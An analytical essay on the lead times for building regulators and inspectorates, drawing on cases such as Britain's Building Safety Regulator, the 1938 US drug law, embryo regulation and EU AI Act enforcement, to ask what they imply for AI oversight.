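# How long it takes to build regulators, testing capacity and international inspectorates, and what this means for AI

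## The stages from recognised danger to working regulator

Governments control dangerous technologies mostly through specialised public bodies, which take years to build. Nuclear reactors, airliners, medicines and chemical weapons each have at least one. A new body needs legal powers, money, an office, trained people, written rules to check things against, and the right to see what it is checking. Its lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it can do its job.

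A regulator decides what companies and people may do, and can penalise those who disobey. In England, for example, nobody may start building a block of flats 18 metres or taller until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design. An inspectorate sends people to check sites in person. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. A testing body measures how a product behaves and reports the result, often with no power to forbid anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government unit, does this for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A standards body writes technical specifications. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, sets the dimensions of shipping containers so that a container loaded in one port fits a lorry in another. One organisation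 often does several of these jobs. The Building Safety Regulator rules on applications, investigates residents' complaints and maintains the official guidance on meeting the building regulations.

The worry with AI is that the technology will develop faster than governments can build institutions to regulate it. Developers release new frontier models every few months, while governments founded the first AI testing bodies only in 2023. The OECD chapter *Regulating for the future* describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. People accept rules fairly easily early in a technology's life, when its effects are still unknown, but less easily once there is evidence of those effects. Lead time makes the dilemma worse, because a government that waits for the evidence then needs more time to build the institution.

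### Six milestones

Between the first alarm and a regulator that works, six events are worth dating separately.

1. Danger publicly recognised: an accident, an inquiry or a scientific warning makes the danger a public matter.
2. Mandate: a law, treaty or order sets out the institution's task and its powers.
3. Opening: the institution has a head, a budget and its first staff.
4. First decision: it completes its first real licence, refusal, test report or inspection.
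5. Steady capacity: trained staff handle the normal caseload on time.
6. Proven authority: the institution has refused or corrected a powerful party.

The Building Safety Regulator is a good test case for these stages because it is recent and the people who ran it have had to explain themselves in public. In June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. The government commissioned a review from Judith Hackitt, whose final report in 2018 recommended a new regulator for higher-risk residential buildings, according to Specification Online's *Inquiry launched into work of Building Safety Regulator* (2025). Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, so the mandate took five years even with an undisputed disaster and support from all parties.

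The regulator opened in stages. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Philip White, who headed the regulator until August 2025, described a two-year set-up programme that began with "literally a blank piece of paper". The first service started in 2021, a year before the Act. Staff commented on the fire safety of tall buildings at the planning stage, and at first they objected to or commented on 57 or 58% of the applications they saw. In 2023 the regulator began using its stronger power, to stop construction until a design passes.

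The Building Safety Regulator has had trouble reaching steady capacity. The law allows it twelve weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. Some applicants waited up to a year, the chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee told Parliament in a debate printed in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). Chris Griffin-McTiernan, the regulator's deputy director of operations, explained the delays to the committee. He said nobody had run such a system before, so planners based the staffing model on hundreds of assumptions, many of which proved wrong. More applications came in than they expected, and each took more hours. Two outside providers of building control stopped work, and about 50 of their projects passed to the regulator by law, without any of the records. Just assembling the team of outside specialists for each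 case took six weeks.

In 2024, managers decided to hire many more staff. Recruitment took six months, and it was another three before the new staff increased output, which then rose from about 50 decisions a month to 209 in August 2025. Even so, the internal target for new buildings was 13 weeks, one more than the law allows. By June 2026 the regulator was deciding new-home cases faster than they arrived, according to Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026). But *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported that approvals were still taking 33 weeks in October. More than nine years after the fire, the regulator had not reached steady capacity.

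The regulator had shown its authority well before then. Its staff turned back about 40% of applications at the first check because documents were missing, and rejected another 30% after a full assessment. They also refused to let people move into finished towers with serious faults, when ministers badly wanted new homes. A regulator need not reach these milestones in order. This one opened its first service before it had its Act, and was refusing powerful applicants before it had enough staff to answer the rest on time.

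### Why quoted lead times disagree

Much of the disagreement between published lead times comes from the choice of start and end points. The Building Safety Regulator took two years to build if one counts only the set-up programme. Measured from the fire, the first service took four years and the Act took five. Steady capacity, which the regulator has yet to reach, will have taken more than nine.

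Short estimates tend to cover only the time between the law passing and the new body opening. One witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that recruiting people, settling an organisational plan and agreeing the mandate with government takes six months to a year. A Canadian official planning a public registry, also on openparliament.ca, estimated that it would take one year to put in place the supporting regulations, an IT system, investigators, a commissioner and the physical office. Both are sensible estimates of the time needed to open.

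A regulator can take longer to reach full capacity than to open. When EU rules ceased to apply in Britain at the end of 2020, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, took over the control of chemicals from several European bodies. A basic version of its registration system went live on time, on 1 January 2021. *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, found that HSE received 414 applications to approve biocidal products (disinfectants, pest killers and the like) in the financial year 2021-22 and completed 39 evaluations. HSE had kept the system going partly by extending old approvals, and it expected to need four more years to reach full capacity. If that forecast held, it would reach full capacity about five years after the system opened.

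The longest figure in common use is the IAEA's ten to fifteen years for nuclear power. It covers the time from when a country first considers nuclear power to when its first plant operates, including construction. The IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024) divides this time into three phases: considering the option, preparing to sign a contract, and carrying out the project. By the end of the second phase, the national regulator should already be able to carry out all its licensing and inspection duties, though perhaps with heavy help from foreign experts. IAEA lecture slides give that phase three to seven years, so going from a national decision to a regulator able to license a reactor takes less than half the time usually quoted.

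The starting point for this figure also changes as people repeat it. The IRDP's *G-OI-OS Generic Guidance on Organizational Structure for a Reactor Regulatory Program*, written for countries that are setting up a reactor regulator, gives the same ten to fifteen years but counts from "the initial policy decision". In the IAEA's scheme, the policy decision comes at the end of the first phase, so the IRDP's count appears to start a whole phase later.

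Some of the variation in build times is real. A registry is easier to run than a reactor licensing office, and would be quicker to build under any definition. But such differences are visible only when both times are measured between the same starting and finishing events.

### The critical path

Some stages can run at the same time, but others can't start until earlier ones finish. Project planners call the longest sequence of dependent stages the critical path, and only shortening that sequence gets the regulator working sooner.

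Suppose a country wants a new safety regulator. It must pass a law, set up the office, hire examiners and train them, in that order. Once the office exists, a separate group can write the technical standards while the office hires and trains examiners.

| Stage (invented figures) | Length | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Setting up the office | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hiring | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
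| Training | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Writing standards | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The stages add up to 8.5 years, but some run at the same time, so the regulator is ready after 6.5 years, when the longer sequence ends. That sequence includes hiring and training and takes 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.5 years. The sequence that includes standards takes 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 years.

Finishing the standards a year early, at year 4 instead of year 5, would save no time, because the examiners would still not complete their training until year 6.5. But if an existing ministry started hiring at year 1.5, six months before the law passes, the recruits would be in place when the office opens at year 3 and would finish training at year 5. That would save a year and a half. Any further saving would require starting both the hiring and the standards earlier, because the standards also take until year 5.

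Real plans have far more parts than the table shows. The IAEA's *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (2020) proposes 197 safety-related actions for the three phases before a first reactor runs. The stages can also vary in length, although the table treats them as fixed. HSE told the National Audit Office that its ability to train and support newcomers limited how fast it could grow, so hiring many people early can lengthen the training that follows.

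Starting early also means preparing for a law before its contents are settled. White's team at the Building Safety Regulator sometimes had to design services without knowing the final form of the detailed regulations. HSE prepared for a chemicals regime covering the whole United Kingdom, until amended legislation in 2020 left Northern Ireland under EU rules and HSE had to support two systems. If Parliament had dropped either scheme, much of the early work would have been wasted. That risk may be worth taking for a government that expects to need the institution anyway, but it is the main argument for waiting if the government is unsure.

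### How far the evidence goes

Few institutions have a well-documented history from first alarm to steady capacity, and most of those are in the United States or other Western countries. Lawyers had the same difficulty with nanotechnology. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, list it with ten other emerging fields, from nuclear technology to neuroscience. That is a small sample from which to draw an average, and the fields have little in common.

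The cases that people remember are also a skewed sample. A bill that dies in committee has no opening date, and an agency that closes after three years seldom gets an official history, so averages over the survivors make institution-building look faster and surer than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because troubled regulators attract inquiries, and the transcripts help researchers reconstruct dates. The Building Safety Regulator is easy to study partly because it went badly. Measuring lead time from a disaster also omits what came before it. White traced many of the regulator's problems to how the construction industry had done business for 40 or 50 years, and a lead time that begins in 2017 excludes those years.

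There is no agreed way to tell when a regulator works. In a 2024 debate on the UK's watchdogs, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, a peer complained that without regular reviews of performance "each inquiry has to start from scratch". The OECD finds that its member governments lag in evaluating rules already in force. Speed is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead. White and Griffin-McTiernan pointed out that they could have met their deadlines far more often by rejecting weak applications at once, instead of going back to the applicants three or four times. That would have improved the statistics, but fewer dangerous buildings would have been repaired.

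Medicines regulation does have a shared scale, on which the World Health Organization (WHO) grades national authorities from level 1 to level 4 using more than 250 indicators, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3*. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system, which is close to what steady capacity means here. Rwanda founded its Food and Drugs Authority in 2018, and WHO announced about six years later, in December 2024, that the country had reached level 3, allAfrica reported. The assessment took nearly two of those years, from December 2022 to October 2024 by the Rwanda FDA's account, so the authority may have been working well for some time before it was certified. In October 2025, Ethiopia became the ninth African country to reach level 3. Most of the world's medicines regulators, including many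 far older than Rwanda's, have not reached it, so they have no lead time to report. The scale grades an authority's legal framework and functions, but doesn't measure how many patients it protects from bad medicines.

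## Passing the law: after a disaster or before one

The British Parliament passed the Building Safety Act five years after the Grenfell fire. The US Congress passed a new drug law in 1938, about eight months after a poisonous medicine killed around a hundred people, but the bill was already four years old when the deaths began. From first draft to signature, the US law took just over five years, about as long as Britain took after Grenfell.

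### How a disaster moves a bill

A disaster first draws the attention of legislators, who have little to spare. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called such disasters "focusing events", meaning events that are sudden, fairly rare, harmful, and known to the public and officials at about the same time. He used news coverage and testimony to Congress to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Earthquakes led to more policy discussion than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had already organised to argue for earthquake safety.

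The next step is to assign blame. The *Introduction* to the essay collection *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) describes how agencies, committees and official commissions look into the causes and ask whether better policy would have prevented the harm. The remedy largely depends on what they find. Prosecutors can deal with a careless company under existing law, but if investigators find that the company broke no law, or only a trivial one, legislators have a reason to write a new one.

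Drafting a regulator's powers from nothing takes months or years, so politicians who want to act quickly turn to a bill that somebody has already written. They also have to hurry. Opponents who could otherwise hold up a bill quietly in committee don't want to be seen doing so just after a disaster, but that reluctance fades as the news moves on. In the United States, unfinished bills also expire at the end of each two-year Congress.

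### The American drug law of 1938

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, assembled a group of officials and outside lawyers to write a replacement. One of the lawyers, Cavers, called what followed "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

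Food and drug businesses operated in every congressional district, so nearly every member had some constituents who disliked the bill. Newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising revenue and barely covered the bill. In five years the New York Times seems to have put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Opponents expected some law to pass eventually and worked to weaken it. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the government's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once. In 1936 both houses passed versions of the bill, but it died because they could not agree which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it.

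That September the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) puts the dead at more than 100, in 15 states. Cavers, writing a year after the event, gave a figure of at least 73 and perhaps over 90. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the 1906 Act, sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the stock. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

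The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding. If the company had called it a solution, Ballentine writes, there would have been no offence. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, used this absurdity to call publicly for a law requiring every medicine on sale to be safe when used as directed. Both houses of Congress asked the Department of Agriculture for a report on the deaths. The department ran the FDA and had drafted the stalled bill, so supporters of the law wrote the official account of why it was needed.

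Within weeks, in a short autumn session of Congress, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a fuller one in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate in May 1938, and a House committee added Chapman's to the old food and drug bill. Apple growers still nearly defeated the combined bill. They feared strict limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit, and persuaded the House to let a single district court block such a rule nationwide. The secretary of agriculture responded that the country would be better off keeping the 1906 Act. Negotiators from the two houses softened the clause, and President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June.

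### What the deaths changed in the bill

The original drafters' job was to improve the existing law, under which the FDA caught offenders after the event, and they did not propose a licensing system for drugs. Cavers thought Congress would have refused anything more ambitious, and doubted that the scientific problems of licensing could be solved at the time. The 1933 bill would have let the FDA seize the elixir for being dangerous rather than for its name, but only once it was on sale. Cavers concluded that the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed the bill at once.

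After the deaths, Congress added premarket approval, which barred manufacturers from selling a new drug until the government had had a chance to review it. Companies had to submit their safety tests, the drug's composition and a description of how they made it. Copeland's version would have made them wait for an official finding that the drug was not unsafe. Under the final Act, they could start selling after 60 days unless the government objected or extended the review, to a maximum of 180 days, so a drug went on sale by default if the reviewers fell behind.

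The deaths helped the rest of the bill much less. Five months later, in March 1938, the Senate gave up on FDA control of advertising and left it to the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties Cavers thought too weak to deter anyone. False advertising had played no part in the elixir case. The new review covered only safety, the problem with the elixir. Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects abroad.

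How much the deaths contributed to the law is still disputed. The FDA's own history, *Part II*, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and driving the bill through Congress. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) treats this as an example of the "tragedy narrative", a general story scholars tell about regulation in which a shocking event angers the public and politicians respond with rules. Carpenter's later book on the FDA argues against that story. According to *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of the book in Asterisk, the deaths received limited news coverage, and sympathy grew only after an official report drew attention to one young girl among the victims. In this account, the FDA and its allies in Congress did more to bring about the law than the catastrophe itself.

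Cavers offers some support. He reports that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that five months after it did, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. That is hard to reconcile with a great public outcry. But Carpenter too, interviewed in WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, named the sulfanilamide tragedy as the main cause of premarket approval. Most likely, Congress would have passed a food and drug law around then anyway, but without the deaths the law would not have included review of new drugs.

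### Law before harm: embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth in Oldham to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The baby was healthy, and there was no injury to justify a regulator. But doctors could now keep human embryos alive in a dish, and no law governed what they could do with them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days.

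The committee took two years, and Parliament took another six to pass a law. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped all embryo research, and it failed only because opponents used up the time allotted to it. The government eventually introduced its own bill with two versions of the clause on research, one allowing it under licence and one forbidding it. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

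The Act came twelve years after the first birth, a far longer delay than for the American drug law and a longer one than for the Building Safety Act. But the new authority started work in August 1991, only nine months after it got its mandate. Parliament's delay had given British regulators six years of practice. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had set up a voluntary licensing authority that did a version of the same job. It visited clinics, reviewed research proposals and issued guidelines, but had no legal power to make anyone comply.

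Embryo regulation came before any serious harm, but researchers were still under pressure. Powell's bill had shown them that their work might be banned entirely, and many campaigned for a strict licensing authority as a much better alternative.

### Rules without a statute: recombinant DNA

Rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, came faster in the United States. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines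 in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

NIH did not need a new law, because it could make compliance a condition of its grants. It already had the money, the expert committees and a relationship with the laboratories. Most of the relevant scientists worked at universities that could not easily do without its funding. The scientists also had reason to expect Congress to legislate if they did nothing.

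The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were binding only on recipients of NIH money, so other companies could ignore them. Congress considered bills in the late 1970s that would have covered everyone, but passed none. The Asilomar organisers had also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme later used the technique. A funding agency can regulate a field through grant conditions when it pays for most of the work. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so governments have much less of this leverage over it.

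### Do only crises produce regulators?

The British embryo authority and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 are both counterexamples to the claim that regulators always follow crises. The Act provided for the licensing of private reactors before any commercial plant had opened in the United States. It could still be true that regulators usually follow crises. Drug review fits that pattern, and so does the new US aviation agency that Congress created in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon.

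The comparative research does not measure how often this happens. *Policy Shock* contains ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, by Balleisen and colleagues, explains that some regulatory change typically followed in these cases. They are useful for comparing responses, which ranged from measures that merely disguised inaction to reorganised institutions and tighter standards, but they can't be used to estimate how many crises led to nothing. Birkland's work measures attention, which often fades without producing a law, let alone a regulator.

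Studies of financial law start with the statutes instead. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major US laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, and finds no overall pattern of responding to crises, though some of the laws did follow emergencies, including the CARES Act, which responded to the pandemic. It attributes the laws to unpredictable events and to people whose proposals changed considerably in Congress. Seven laws from one country and one industry are too few to estimate how often laws follow crises. Romano, in *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, compares US banking crises with the major banking laws, and has to explain why the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders in the 1980s, had a smaller effect on regulation.

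Historians who call an episode a crisis only if it led to a law will also find that crises nearly always lead to laws. Well before 1937, the FDA had put together an exhibition of legal products that were hurting people, which journalists called the Chamber of Horrors. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and a worthless cure for diabetes. Campbell also knew of deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, another new drug. None of this was enough to pass the bill. The elixir killed quickly, and investigators could trace every death to one product from one company.

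A focusing event also doesn't have to hurt anyone. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation, and legislators added a chapter to cover such models. As in 1938, they could add to a bill already in progress, which was easier than starting another.

### After the vote

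A disaster can speed up the passage of a law, but it doesn't speed up the training of new staff. The new-drug section of the 1938 Act took effect on the day Roosevelt signed it, while most of the Act took effect a year later. So FDA staff who had spent their careers pursuing bad products now had to judge safety data before a product went on sale. The Building Safety Regulator, created after the Grenfell fire, also had to wait for its extra recruits to become useful. A slow, calm debate at least leaves time to practise before the law passes, as the voluntary authority did in Britain.

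Defenders of waiting reply that a regulator will sooner or later have to refuse somebody powerful, and will then need politicians to back it. After a disaster, bereaved families and a frightened public give politicians a reason to do so. A regulator founded as a precaution has no such supporters, so a minister can underfund it without much risk. On this view, an early law may be worth little because nobody will enforce it.

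A regulator set up before a disaster does risk lacking support, but support can come from other sources, and the support a disaster creates fades. Eight years after the Grenfell fire, the Building Safety Regulator was working under ministers impatient for new homes. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which was not set up in response to a disaster, had the support of clinics and scientists. They needed its licences to reassure the public, and a Parliament that had once voted to ban their research, that somebody was supervising the work. However, a regulator that depends on the support of the people it licenses may hesitate to refuse them.

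## Using an existing agency or creating a new one

Legislators who create new powers can give them to an existing agency or set up a new one. In 1938 Congress gave the review of new drugs to the FDA, which already had inspectors and chemists. In 1990 the British Parliament created a new authority for embryo research. Most cases fall between the two. *Paths to an AI Agency* (Kelly, 2024) looked at how the US government had set up 13 agencies and offices, and found that the government tended to combine existing units rather than start from nothing.

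### What an existing agency has on the first day

An existing agency has legal personality, so it can sign a lease, employ people and go to court in its own name. It also has pay scales, a payroll and authority to hire. Its inspectors may already have the power to enter premises, and they know whom to call at the companies they visit. A new body has to acquire all of this before it can open. By the Canadian estimates quoted earlier, that takes six months to a year, which is roughly the time that using an existing agency can save.

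British ministers placed the Building Safety Regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had been inspecting workplaces since 1975. HSE already had managers, lawyers and offices, but it had never approved designs for blocks of flats, so Philip White's team at the new regulator still had to work out the procedures and find people who could apply them. In 2025 ministers announced that they would move the regulator out of HSE to a separate body.

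An existing agency's pay scales, duties and ties to industry can also cause problems. Civil service pay scales let an agency hire at once, but seldom at salaries that compete with technology companies'. Its older duties may conflict with the new one. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, until Congress split the commission in 1974. Good relations with an industry help inspectors get information, but can also make them reluctant to refuse a licence to people they have worked with for years.

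### A merger and a transfer

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the best-known cautionary example of reusing existing agencies on a large scale. Congress created it in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it opened in January 2003. Most of its 22 component agencies joined that March, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

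The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in the same year. It explained that several of the 22 agencies already had major management problems, and that failure could have serious consequences for national security. In *Department of Homeland Security* (2007), GAO warned that successfully transforming a large organisation can take "at least 5 to 7 years", even when the reorganisation is less demanding than this one.

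DHS took longer. After ten years it had carried out just over 60% of GAO's 1,800 recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Faulted for Program Fragmentation* (2013). GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) shows that the department's IT and financial management were still on the high-risk list in March 2025. In a May 2026 letter to members of Congress, GAO (2026) traced problems in DHS's financial systems back to the department's creation.

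These figures measure how long it took to integrate the department, not how soon it could do its job. Customs officers kept inspecting cargo throughout the merger. But the merger did change priorities. Critics blamed the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 partly on the department's focus on terrorism, and in 2006 Congress gave FEMA back some of its independence. GAO's figure of five to seven years comes from its work on mergers and acquisitions, so it is a poor guide to how long it takes to build an AI regulator with a few hundred staff. Kelly found that smaller agencies were easier to create and tended to have clearer mandates.

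Congress reused existing agencies more selectively after the financial crisis of 2008. Seven agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers, and reformers argued that most of them treated it as less important than keeping banks solvent. A July 2010 law moved their powers to protect borrowers, and some of their staff, to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Treasury officials prepared the bureau while it had no director, and it opened on 21 July 2011, a year after the law was signed.

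The CFPB could supervise large banks from its first day, because that power already existed and experienced bank examiners came with it. It could not use its new power to supervise payday lenders and other companies outside banking until it had a director. Republican senators blocked the nominee, Richard Cordray, and President Obama appointed him without a Senate vote in January 2012. The bureau announced its first enforcement action, against Capital One, that July. It therefore opened one year after the law passed and imposed its first penalty two years after, in a field where the government already employed many bank examiners.

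### New duties for old agencies

A government can also give its agencies new duties without otherwise changing them. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether US agencies had carried out 45 requirements on AI from two presidential orders, issued in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They searched public sources in October and November 2022 and could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements.

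Some of the missing work was basic. The 2019 order required agencies to publish plans for how they would regulate AI, but about 88% of the agencies that probably had to write one had not. Roughly half or more had not published the inventory of their own AI uses that the 2020 order required. Lawrence and her co-authors attribute this to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions about who had to comply. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry.

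The study is good evidence that assigning an agency a job does not give it the capacity to do that job. It is much weaker evidence for creating a new agency, because it had no new agency to compare with the old ones, and a new one would have had to recruit from the same small pool. The study relied on public documents, so agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it. Most of the duties also concerned research, planning and the government's own use of AI, and an agency that is slow to file an inventory can still inspect factories quickly. But agencies did especially poorly on the plans for regulating AI, which are closer to a regulator's work.

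### Who should oversee AI

Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether the danger comes from particular uses or from the models themselves. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, the medical device regulator already knows which misreadings are dangerous, while a new AI agency would have to learn this. But no sector regulator is clearly responsible for a frontier model that can break into computer networks.

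People who worry most about the models tend to want a new agency that can license them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a new agency to a US Senate committee in May 2023, and Kelly lists Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley among those who proposed one that year. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, into an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers. This would create a new regulator around an existing staff. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends making the testing body independent, but says it should not become a regulator.

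Companies may share less with testers who can also punish them, but testers who depend on a company's goodwill can lose their access whenever the company chooses. Unlike a testing body, a licensing regulator would also need standards for judging applications, procedures for appeals and enough examiners to decide on time.

The US government put its AI testing body, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and does not regulate. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept it there in 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. NIST gave the unit a legal home and a reputation for neutral technical work, so it could start without waiting for Congress. But NIST cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI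 Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

Britain relies on its existing regulators to oversee AI, such as those for data protection, competition and product safety, with some support from central government. In January 2025 the government agreed that it needed a law specifically on AI and promised to consult on one shortly. It also promised to help regulators write guidance for their own sectors (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The sector approach was still in place in September 2026, though a government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*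 (2026) warned against assuming that it would always be enough. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government was examining how its existing institutions needed to respond and had ruled nothing out, but he did not propose a new regulator.

Two parliamentary committees have called for more than this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but nobody coordinates them, so some victims have no way to get redress. It wants a new oversight body, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of any legal power to demand access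 to models. A central support unit can train sector regulators and pass on advice, but it can't fill a gap like that without legislation.

In October, British ministers proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But they want international agreement on safeguards before they introduce a dedicated AI law, Business Quarter reported in December (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). That same month, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended sector-based oversight and rejected compulsory outside testing before release. He argued that Britain depends on American AI systems and that stricter rules could make them harder to get (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

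### National authorities under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, while the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Commission does this through its AI Office, set up in January 2024 inside an existing department. The office gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026, and by 1 September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, Mills reported. An existing institution and two and a half years of preparation helped the Commission act within a month. However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff that July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

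The 27 member states had until 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force, to name their own authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that only Denmark and Lithuania had legally done so by then. A week before the deadline, 21 governments had not sent their parliaments a bill. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both required authorities, twelve that had got partway and six that had named neither.

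*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 30 European countries and found that about two-thirds were spreading enforcement across existing authorities rather than creating new ones. The delays came before those authorities could act. Pinto says this was because ministries and agencies argued over who should get which powers, parliaments were slow to pass the necessary laws, and elections interrupted the work. The French government spent months dividing the job and ended up with 17 market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products already on sale. Using existing agencies can make this stage slower, because each has its own powers to defend. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports officials saying that, even after designation, there would be no quick way to coordinate so many regulators with different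 structures and limited capacity.

States that chose to create a new agency had the same problem. Spain founded a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act was final, but in June 2026 its bill to complete the national arrangements was still pending. Poland's bill for a new AI commission had passed only the lower house. All nine states that had finished by then relied on existing agencies or ministers. This is weak evidence for using existing bodies, because nearly every state did so, including most of those that were late.

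Designating an authority on time may settle little about enforcement, as Denmark shows. It was one of the two states on time in 2025, but when the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, including labels for deepfakes, its government had still not decided who would enforce them. Its bill on supervision had lapsed with the March general election, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, pointed out that anyone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

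### Which stages reuse shortens

Using an existing agency mainly shortens the stage between mandate and opening. In the first section's invented example, the new regulator was ready after 6.5 years. Placing it inside an existing agency would remove most of the year spent setting up an office, so it would be ready after about 5.5 years.

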